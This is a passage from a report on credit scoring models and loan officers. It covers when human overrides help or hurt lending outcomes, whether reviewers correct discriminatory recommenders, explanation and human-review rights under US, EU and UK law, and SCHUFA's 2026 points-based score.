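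Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the loans that defaulted and found broadly similar patterns. This is reassuring about the other loans, but it leaves out the cases in which an override could have done the most damage. When they assumed that borrowers want a fixed amount of money whatever their limit, only two of the five measures of soft information remained statistically significant, along with one of the four measures of aversion and fatigue. All three measures of personal ties, supervision and pressure to approve remained significant, so the evidence that these make overrides worse is the most robust in the paper.

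The lender also loses unusually little when borrowers fall behind. About 16% of the loans met its definition of default, a payment more than ten days late, but the lender nearly always recovered the principal. It could put pressure on borrowers through their relatives and business associates, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. The rule that repayment must be at least 83% likely assumes that a default costs five times the profit on a good loan. But at this company a late payer may still be profitable, so approving people the model would refuse is less risky than elsewhere.

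Finally, the researchers saw only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on people it refused. They argue that this does little harm because officers rarely refuse anyone the model would approve, so in most of the missing cases the officer and the model agreed. Liu accepts this for the average contribution but not for the effect of soft information. If officers approve applicants against the model's advice only when they have heard something encouraging, the results for favourable comments could partly reflect which applicants officers chose to approve. Liu suggests that the company report how many applicants its officers refused against the model's advice. A share below 5% would matter little, while 20% to 30% would call for more caution.

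### Bonuses for lending more

Officers will not use soft information well if their employer pays them to ignore it. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a 2005 pilot at a large American bank that wanted its small-business loan officers to find new customers. About half kept their fixed salaries. The others received 80% of their old salary and a bonus, half of which depended on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided.

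Officers on the bonus scheme made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The officers approved more of the applications they already had, rather than attracting more or better ones, and the default rate rose by 24%. The new loans looked as safe on paper as the old ones, so Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers were overlooking unfavourable soft information. An officer who has doubts after interviewing an applicant can easily keep them to herself if the file looks good and a refusal would cost her money.

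The bonuses also made repayment harder to predict. Credit scores and a statistical model of default predicted it well for loans made by officers on fixed salaries, but not for loans made by officers on bonuses. The predictions failed mainly for loans larger than the bank had usually made. A model trained while officers were filtering out doubtful applicants may therefore become less accurate when they stop.

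The bank assigned officers to the scheme not at random but by which of two personnel computer systems held their records, a leftover from a merger. The two groups had handled similar applications with similar results the previous year, so it is fairly likely that the bonuses caused the difference. Defaults rose even though officers lost their eligibility if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

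### When discretion pays

The argument for discretion is strongest when an officer knows a fact that the model lacks, such as a lawsuit about to end or a customer's reason for paying late. It is also strong when the economy has changed since the lender trained its model. It is weak when an application is difficult only because the file is complicated, since models have usually handled complicated files better than people. An underwriter who received all the difficult applications could therefore improve some of the decisions but would be likely to make others worse.

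A lender could instead ask officers to name the fact behind each override and explain why it could not have been in the model's data. This would make it harder to approve someone out of friendship or to meet a target, though an officer could still invent a reason. To find out whether the overrides made money, the lender would need a comparison like the one in the trade credit experiment. It could let officers override the model on a random selection of applications and compare the profits on those with the profits on the rest, without having to guess how borrowers would have behaved on terms they never received.

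## Whether human reviewers correct a discriminatory model

An override can earn a lender money and still be unfair. A loan officer who favours people from her own country may approve only good borrowers among them and turn away equally good borrowers from elsewhere. European Union law nevertheless relies on human oversight to protect against discrimination by models. This works only if reviewers notice the discrimination, are willing to act on it, and don't add any of their own. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this by giving bank staff a recommender that openly favoured men and Germans.

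### A recommender that favoured men and Germans

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 adults in Italy and Germany, on 16 and 17 February 2023, to act as applicants whose behaviour they could measure. Each applicant decided how much to repay, from 0 to 300 points, if someone lent them 100 points that grew to 300. The average repayment they chose was 108 points. The applicants also added up numbers for five minutes to provide a measure of performance for a parallel experiment on hiring.

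The researchers then trained two models for lending and two for hiring. All four used the applicant's age, education, income and score on a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence, which they called an interview. In each pair, the discriminatory model also used gender and nationality, and the fair model did not. The researchers had first tried to correct the bias by giving some applicants more weight in the training data, but they could not correct for gender and nationality at the same time.

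"Fair" therefore means only that the model did not use gender or nationality directly. Experts at a later workshop questioned whether this was enough, since income and other facts can partly reveal an applicant's gender.

Between 24 June and 30 August 2023, 705 banking and 706 human resources professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third had no recommender, a third had the fair one and a third had the discriminatory one. The recommender gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. Bank staff earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants repaid.

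The researchers told staff that the discriminatory system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A table showed that the system gave high importance to being male and low importance to being German. A reviewer at a real bank would rarely get such a clear warning.

### Equal reliance on both systems

Staff followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had predicted that staff would follow the fair system more often than the discriminatory one, but they did not.

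Human review did not remove the discrimination because each system shifted staff decisions slightly toward its own recommendations, and staff resisted the discriminatory system no more than the other. Whether their final decisions were biased therefore depended partly on which system the researchers had given them.

The lending results show how little the bank staff gained from the advice.

| Average repayment on a loan of 100 points | Discriminatory system | Fair system | No system |
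|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom staff chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Applicants whom the system recommended | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |

Staff did about as well as random choice would have, with or without a recommender. They would have earned more by following either system, although the figures may exaggerate this advantage because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 applicants.

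Low reliance on the system's advice also weakened the discrimination. Suppose a system recommends the man in each of 100 pairs of equally good male and female applicants. A fully automated lender would choose the man in all 100 pairs, while staff who followed the advice 55% of the time would choose him in 55. Review would remove most of the bias, but only because staff ignored much of the advice, whether good or bad, so a bank could get the same protection by not using the system.

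### The biases that reviewers brought with them

Without a recommender, bank staff showed no clear bias by gender or nationality. Hiring and lending staff together, however, chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time and tended to favour applicants from their own country. The results below also combine the two groups, so they may reflect hiring decisions more than lending decisions.

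The fair system removed the preference for women, but it did not change German staff's bias against Italians. The discriminatory system made staff less likely to choose Italians. It had a larger effect on Italian staff, who had shown no such bias without it.

The discriminatory system's effect on gender bias is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a shorter conference paper, concludes that the system turned a bias against men into one against women. The full report describes a weaker bias against men overall, with a reversal among male staff. The system's grades for gender had only a marginal influence on choices, while its grades for nationality had a clear one. The evidence that reviewers passed on the system's discrimination is therefore stronger for nationality than for gender.

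Gaudeul and colleagues were also concerned that a fair system might help prejudiced staff discriminate more precisely. Suppose a loan officer prefers male borrowers enough to accept up to 2 percentage points of extra default risk. If an accurate model puts a man's risk at 6% and a woman's at 5%, the officer chooses the man. Without the model, the officer might have misjudged the risks as 8% and 4% and chosen the woman.

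The researchers found no sign of this. Staff had stated their preferences before making any choices, and these preferences influenced their decisions about equally with either system or with none. But staff relied on the advice so little that this was a weak test.

A bank could not have found these biases by asking its staff. Staff rated the two systems as about equally fair, even though they had read that one discriminated. Those who said they relied on the recommender did not follow it noticeably more often than other staff did.

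The experiment gave staff little reason to correct the discriminatory system. Nobody instructed them to prevent discrimination, and bank staff earned more if the applicants they chose repaid more. Staff could not speak to the applicants and had no information that the model lacked. Reviewers with clear instructions and more information might do better.

### Company interests and missing guidance

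After the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals who had taken part. Some said they would follow their employer's policy even if it favoured certain kinds of applicant. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Finance staff at a follow-up workshop said seeing good results would make them trust the recommendations more. But a lender usually can't provide this feedback for the applicants it refused, who are the most likely to have suffered discrimination.

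Many interviewees doubted that a model could assess how an applicant's circumstances fit together as well as they could. Liu's research on Chinese loan officers suggests the opposite, since those officers mostly weighed each fact separately. The experiment's explanations may have encouraged the mistake, because the researchers produced them with LIME, which can make a complex model look as if it only adds up the separate effect of each fact.

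Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are. But if staff see their job as representing the bank, they are unlikely to resist a discriminatory model unless the bank tells them that doing so is part of the job.

### What a reviewer has the power to change

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how human review works in German consumer lending. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. They do not give the interview dates. They had no data on loan outcomes, so their study can describe the conditions in which reviewers work but not how good the decisions are. The interviewees said the lenders' systems used fixed rules, not machine learning.

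These systems show a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who can look at other information and decide largely independently of the system. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the research institute behind the study, reports that front-desk staff have no authority over clear cases and decide only exceptional ones. An adviser who suspects that a red light is discriminatory may be able to ask for an exception, but usually can't reverse the refusal herself.

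This limits how much discrimination a risk analyst can correct. If a model overestimates the risk of lending to women, some women who deserve a green light will get a yellow one, and some who deserve a yellow light will get a red one. The analyst sees the women wrongly given a yellow light but may never see those wrongly given a red one.

Sending uncertain cases to people can also create a new inequality. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that models are often less certain about groups with little lending history. If a model flags 10% of established residents and 25% of recent immigrants as uncertain, the immigrants are two and a half times as likely to face a slower review and the prejudices of an individual analyst. Sargeant, Jorgensen and their co-authors prefer to show the analyst the uncertain prediction with a warning instead of withholding it, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows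 whether this would improve decisions.

Reviewers also need to understand the system. Züger and colleagues found that some staff called the rule-based systems AI, and that even people involved in lending sometimes overestimated what the systems could do. These misunderstandings could lead staff to trust recommendations too much or too little. Reviewers can also lack information about the customer. One banking expert complained that online application forms had no space for free text, so customers could not describe unusual circumstances.

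Reading a file properly takes time. A reviewer with 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, while the officers Chen and colleagues studied talked to each applicant for about half an hour. Züger and colleagues cite workload, stress and fatigue as influences on human judgement but did not measure them.

Züger and colleagues suggest that staff who fear serious consequences for mistakes may examine a file for longer but be less willing to depart from the recommendation. If the bank counts only defaults as mistakes, a discriminatory refusal will never appear in a reviewer's record, so she has little reason to look for one.

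### Accepting everything and overriding selectively

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) distinguishes meaningful oversight, which improves decisions, from oversight that is a formality. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation provides only the second kind. A reviewer who overrides some recommendations in a biased way does influence decisions, but makes them less fair.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans and are equally likely to repay. A discriminatory model refuses 200 of the men and 300 of the women. The table shows what three invented reviewers might do with those refusals.

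| Reviewer | Men's refusals overturned | Women's refusals overturned | Men finally refused | Women finally refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Overrides in a biased way | 60 | 20 | 140 | 280 |
| Corrects the model | 20 | 120 | 180 | 180 |

The first reviewer leaves the gap between men and women at 100, and the second widens it to 140. A bank that counted only overrides might still prefer the second reviewer, because she overrides the model 80 times and appears to be doing her job.

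If a reviewer accepts everything, the bank's records would show almost no overrides, and perhaps decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file. But a careful reviewer might also rarely override a very good model. To tell the two apart, a bank could add test files with obvious mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. If a careful reviewer would catch at least half of these mistakes, she would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing ten in a row.

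To find biased overrides, the bank would have to compare how a reviewer treats men and women with similar model scores, and also know who repaid. The comparison alone isn't enough because the reviewer who corrects the model also treats men and women differently, overturning six times as many refusals of women as of men. If the women a reviewer approves against the model's advice repay more often than the men, the reviewer is probably setting a higher standard for women.

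*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, applies similar reasoning to prices. If loans to one group are consistently more profitable, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. The audit found that the lender's model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women.

A reviewer who sees one file at a time would struggle to notice such an error. Suppose a model gives 1,000 women a 10% chance of default when their true chance is 8%. About 80 will default instead of the 100 the model predicted, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. A reviewer who handled only 50 of these loans would see about four defaults instead of five and have no reason to suspect the model.

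The bank therefore needs to keep the model's original recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reason, and the eventual repayment, and analyse them together. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend that staff explain their overrides and that organisations check both the model and the final decisions for bias. A bank that tested only the model could have approved the fair system in their study without noticing that German staff still favoured Germans.

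*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) found that regular examinations by American regulators could lead companies to keep checking for discrimination, although their efforts did not eliminate it. According to the study, the examinations depend on regulators' discretion, so a new administration can quickly change them.

### Context, appeals and responsibility

Human review is most useful when the application form does not capture an applicant's circumstances. One adviser interviewed by Züger and colleagues described a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover those ten months, but the system recorded him as having no income. Another banker recalled a colleague manually processing a home loan for parents on parental leave.

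Jiang, Lee and Maingi studied many more loans. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, they found that working with a local loan officer raised approval rates for American home loans in 2018 and 2019, by 0.64 percentage points for purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing. The additional borrowers did not appear to be riskier. This supports the claim that people can find good borrowers whom a more distant process would miss, but it doesn't show that local officers correct a discriminatory model.

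Discretion can also make an applicant's chances depend on who reads the file. The World Bank's finance blog reports that minority mortgage applicants were 1.6% less likely to be refused by a minority loan officer than by a white one. Refusal rates alone can't show whether the white officers were too strict or the minority officers were more lenient or better informed. One of the German advisers said colleagues had turned down a business because another company in the same industry had once defaulted.

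Another argument for human review is that it gives applicants someone to appeal to. Appeals work best for factual mistakes. Most participants in the FCA's experiment noticed wrong data, and a reviewer with the authority to change the decision could easily correct such mistakes. An applicant is much less likely to recognise discrimination, because everything in her file may be accurate and she can't see how the model treated similar men. Even if her appeal succeeds, the model will treat the next woman the same way unless somebody corrects it.

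Human review also makes a particular person responsible for the decision. But Züger and colleagues warn that firms may use reviewers as scapegoats for decisions the reviewers had no real power to influence. Reviewers may also not feel responsible. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh which found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they hold whoever told them to use it responsible. In the German banks, managers set the rules behind the traffic light, so they have more power than any reviewer to stop the system from discriminating.

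## What the law requires by way of explanation and human review

Staff who doubt a model's refusal may have no power to reverse it, so a refused applicant may have to rely on her own legal rights. American law entitles her to the main reasons for the refusal, whether a model or a person made the decision. If a model refused her without real human involvement, data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives her more rights, including the right to have a person review her case.

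The applicant from the invented one-line model illustrates the differences. She uses 90% of her credit limits, has missed two payments and has a six-year credit history. Compared with the average applicant, her credit use counts against her most, followed by her missed payments. Suppose a lender uses a model to refuse her and nobody reads her file.

### Main reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress added a duty to explain refusals in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The same duty applies if it closes her account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise her credit limit.

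A lender can't just tell a rejected applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official comments on Regulation B, published by the CFPB, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender must give a main reason even if the applicant would find it puzzling. If a car lender's model marks down older cars, and that was a main reason for the denial, the lender has to list "age of automobile" in the denial notice.

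The comments also cover decisions that involve both a scoring model and an underwriter. If the lender refuses an applicant because of her score, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If her score passes but an underwriter refuses her, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the underwriter then refuses her, the lender must give reasons from both stages. But neither the act nor Regulation B entitles her to have a person review a refusal based on her score.

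Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them. These factors don't replace the lender's own reasons for refusing her. For example, a short credit history might have lowered her score the most, while the lender refused her mainly because of her credit use.

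### The withdrawn American guidance on complex models

These rules are much older than machine learning, and the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explained how they applied to opaque models. The agency concluded that a lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

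A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), stated that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. Lenders also could not use broad reasons that obscured the real ones, according to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023). For instance, a lender that marked an applicant down for shopping at particular stores could not just write "purchasing history".

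The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)). In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on firms and cutting back its own enforcement, but did not object specifically to either circular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while it reviewed the documents.

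The withdrawal did not change the act, Regulation B or the official comments, which the 2022 circular mostly quoted. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but did not change the requirement to give reasons. The main amendment, described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), removed the test under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disadvantaged a protected group. The comments still require reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, which a lender will struggle to give if it can't tell why its model refused someone.

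The CFPB is now less likely to take action against such a lender. NCLC advises consumer lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits, although courts do not have to adopt the reasoning in them.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A lender can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets her ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

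These rights seemed to leave a gap when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. The lender could say that its own staff had decided, and the credit agency could say that it had only supplied a number. The Court of Justice closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her in outline how it calculated scores but kept the factors and their weights secret.

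The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. The ruling doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on the score to meet this test. A bank whose underwriters consider the score alongside other factors could argue that it falls outside the ruling, but it would need records showing that some applicants with low scores got loans.

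On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

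The Court suggested that one way to comply would be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. This procedure is meant to reconcile corporate secrecy with consumer rights, which Bednarz and Przhedetsky consider impossible. An applicant would still need the time and patience to pursue a dispute over what may be a small loan.

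### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Lenders must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the act, explains that lenders must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

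None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026. The act will generally cover a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly.

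Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an applicant can ask for an explanation if a lender bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* sets out. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't depend on the decision being fully automated, so it would also cover a decision by an underwriter who used the system's score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

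It isn't clear whether a credit applicant can use Article 86 today. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classes credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027, and the applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed the article if they had wanted it to take effect later.

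The act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The rule-based traffic-light systems that Züger and colleagues studied in German banks may therefore fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and covers a points table as well as a neural network.

A separate law on consumer credit, Directive 2023/2225, may matter more to borrowers in the meantime. Member states must apply the rules implementing it from 20 November 2026, and it covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and request a review of the decision. These rights apply even if the assessment isn't solely automated, so a lender can't avoid them by adding a human underwriter.

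### The amended rules in the United Kingdom

British law used to contain its own version of Article 22, which largely prohibited fully automated decisions with significant effects, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it, and the new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Lenders may now make such decisions more freely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

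Parliament did not specify how much information is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, takes a demanding view in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM). *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026) states that a firm must explain the particular outcome and may not just repeat its privacy notice. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it found. When the lender tells the applicant its decision, it should also explain how to challenge it. The lender must normally act on a challenge within a month.

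A lender could argue that "information about decisions" means less than this, and the ICO issued the guidance as a draft. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reports that the final version was due later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice. British courts may take the two European rulings into account but don't have to follow them, because the Court of Justice made them after its decisions stopped binding the United Kingdom.

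Under the new rules, British lenders still need not give reasons for many refusals in which a person was properly involved. But if the decision was fully automated, the lender must now tell the applicant about it without waiting for her to ask.

The FCA adds more general requirements. Belton and colleagues, citing the FCA's 2024 update on AI, write that its regulatory framework "does not speak directly to explainability of AI systems". But under the Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how firms treat retail customers, firms must meet customers' information needs and equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must also test their communications and monitor the effects.

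The Duty doesn't entitle a refused applicant to a list of reasons, but it covers services that the rules on automated decisions seldom reach, such as a robo-adviser whose customer makes the final choice. It is also the only one of these British rules that requires firms to find out whether customers understood what they received. A lender that sent a complete but confusing letter could meet formal disclosure requirements and still fall short of the Duty.

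### One refusal under each set of rules

The table shows what the refused applicant could expect in each place and what would change if an underwriter had properly considered her case and made the decision.

| Law | What she can get after an automatic refusal | How she gets it | If an underwriter had decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Main reasons | In the notice, or by asking | Still owed, based on what the underwriter reviewed |
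| EU: GDPR | Procedure and principles applied to her data, and human review | By asking | Usually not owed, unless the decision drew strongly on a credit agency's score |
| EU: consumer credit directive | Explanation of the assessment, and a review | By asking | Still owed if the assessment involved automated processing |
| EU: AI Act | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | By asking, with certainty only from December 2027 | Still owed if the decision was based on the system's output |
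| UK: amended data protection rules | Information about the decision, and human review | Information from the lender, review by asking | Not owed |

An American notice might list "proportion of balances to credit limits", "delinquent past obligations" and "length of credit history". It would be short and would arrive within 30 days, but the lender wouldn't have to tell the applicant that her credit use was too high, or by how much. She could guess that it was too high, but if the reason were "age of automobile", she might not know whether a newer or an older car would help.

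A German lender that followed the Court's suggestion would tell her that it combined three facts from her file into a score, that high credit use and missed payments lowered the score, and that she would have been approved with credit use of 65%, which would give her a target. Under the AI Act, the lender would also have to tell her whether she was refused by the model without a person reading her file, or by an underwriter who relied on the model's score.

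A British letter that met the ICO's draft guidance would name the same factors and describe the data the lender used and the period the data covered. If the lender listed all the data, as the data overview in the FCA's experiment did, the applicant could notice that one of the missed payments was not hers, or that her income was missing.

None of these laws prescribes a single method for choosing the main factors, so the main reason she is given could still depend on whom the lender compares her with. A notice listing both credit use and missed payments would usually satisfy the law, but a lender that gave only one reason would have to choose between them.

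### What counts as real human involvement

Under British law, a decision is fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The act doesn't define the phrase, except to require firms to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator proposes that the person involved should

- review the decision early enough to affect the outcome
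- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

These criteria apply to each decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a lender's model refuses 1,000 people and an underwriter properly reviews 50 of them before the letters go out, the other 950 refusals are still fully automated. Designing the model or entering an applicant's data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO's examples include a bank whose algorithm sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer complains. Because that review comes after the decision, it counts only as the human intervention that the bank must provide anyway.

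By this test, the front-desk adviser in a German bank who can't reverse a red light isn't meaningfully involved, even if she talks to the customer and prints the letter. A risk analyst who receives a yellow light and can decide independently probably is meaningfully involved. EU regulators apply a similar standard to Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review can't be a token gesture.

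Firms may overestimate how involved their staff are in decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automation were probably making fully automated decisions, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports. Lenders may be more careful than employers, but it could also be doubtful whether an underwriter with five minutes for each file is involved enough to keep the decision from being fully automated.

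The definition matters because applicants lose protections when a decision meets it. If the British lender pays underwriters to review all 1,000 refusals properly, the amended rules no longer require it to give those applicants information about the decision or a second review. This makes sense if the underwriters correct the model's mistakes, but the experiments give little assurance that they will. The ICO's criteria cover what a reviewer is able to do and how she does it, but don't measure whether her decisions are better than the model's.

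The ICO asks firms to monitor the results of reviews that applicants request. If reviewers often change the decision, the model may have a fault that also affects applicants who never asked for a review. Firms should also record how a person took part in each decision, which would help a regulator or court tell a real review from a formality.

The British test may also change, because the 2025 act allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

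## How firms have changed their models, services and staffing

SCHUFA, the German credit agency at the centre of the first of the two European rulings, used to keep the formula behind its scores secret. It now publishes the points that make up its main consumer score. Other firms have left their models unchanged but given staff the final say, let customers set limits, or written rules for overrides. Some of these changes make decisions easier to understand or more accurate, while others mainly make people more willing to accept them.

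### A credit score with published points

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. It launched its new score on 17 March 2026 and replaced about 250 pieces of data with 12 criteria, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the points for each criterion, taken from SCHUFA's website two days after the launch.

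| Criterion | Points | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100–264 | None on record |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | An old contract |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | An old card |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line, or one over two years old |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None |
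| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or three years at most |
| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | A loan repaid as agreed |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | A current mortgage or guarantee |
| Identity check | 0–38 | A completed check |

The scale runs from 100, the sum of the lowest values, to 999, the sum of the highest. Someone with an unresolved payment problem gets no score, and SCHUFA tells the company making the inquiry that the problem exists. Once the person has paid, they get 100 points for this criterion, then 135 after a year and 152 after two. After three years the problem no longer counts against them.

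SCHUFA says it redesigned its score because the way people borrow has changed since its last update in 2016, and because people want control over their own data. Huertas notes that SCHUFA describes its greater openness as voluntary, while commentators think the court rulings left it little choice. Both explanations may be partly right. According to an article reposted by the trade association BIIA, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began opening up its procedures soon after taking office, several years before the new score appeared.

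A free online account shows people their data and score, which SCHUFA updates every quarter. Because the score is a simple sum, they can work out counterfactual explanations. For example, SCHUFA gives 71 points to someone with two inquiries from outside banking, such as from online shops, in the past 12 months, and 99 points to someone with one or none. A person with two inquiries will gain 28 points once the older one is more than a year old.

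Published points also let people make comparisons that they may not like. For example, a man who settled an unpaid debt a year ago, has lived in the same house for 20 years and is paying off a mortgage gets 135 + 94 + 55 = 284 points on those three criteria. A woman who has never missed a payment, but who rents and moved last month, gets 264 + 0 + 0 = 264. If they are equal on everything else, he has the better score. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion with statistics showing that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to have payment difficulties. He may be the safer borrower, but she could follow the whole calculation and still find it unfair.

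Some people objected to the criteria behind the new SCHUFA score. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses cases from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. One person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another had more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts, but scored only 695. None of the 12 criteria covers savings or income. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a bank's guide for customers, explains that the score assesses risk from past contracts, not someone's financial situation.

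A 22-year-old complained that the score treated circumstances normal for his age as risks. SCHUFA says it does not use age, but three of the criteria, worth up to 244 points together, give more points to people who have had a bank contract, a card or an address for longer. According to SCHUFA, about two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 still have a "good" or "excellent" score.

Other people in the report did not understand their scores. When they asked why their rating had fallen, they got only a general description of the method. One of these complaints dates from the day after the launch, when few people can have had time to explore the new account, but similar ones arrived in May. The advice centres picked out striking cases, so the report can't show how common such problems are.

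According to SCHUFA figures quoted by Huertas, 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class under the new formula, 9% moved to a better one and 8% to a worse one. If those shares apply to everyone in SCHUFA's files, the change in formula alone moved about 5.4 million people into a worse class. These figures do not show which formula is more accurate. To test that, SCHUFA would have to track repayment among people whom the old and new scores rate differently. SCHUFA says tests by its business customers confirmed the new score's accuracy, but Huertas advises lenders to check whether 12 criteria are enough for them, because the simpler score may distinguish less finely between borrowers.

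### Which score the lender uses

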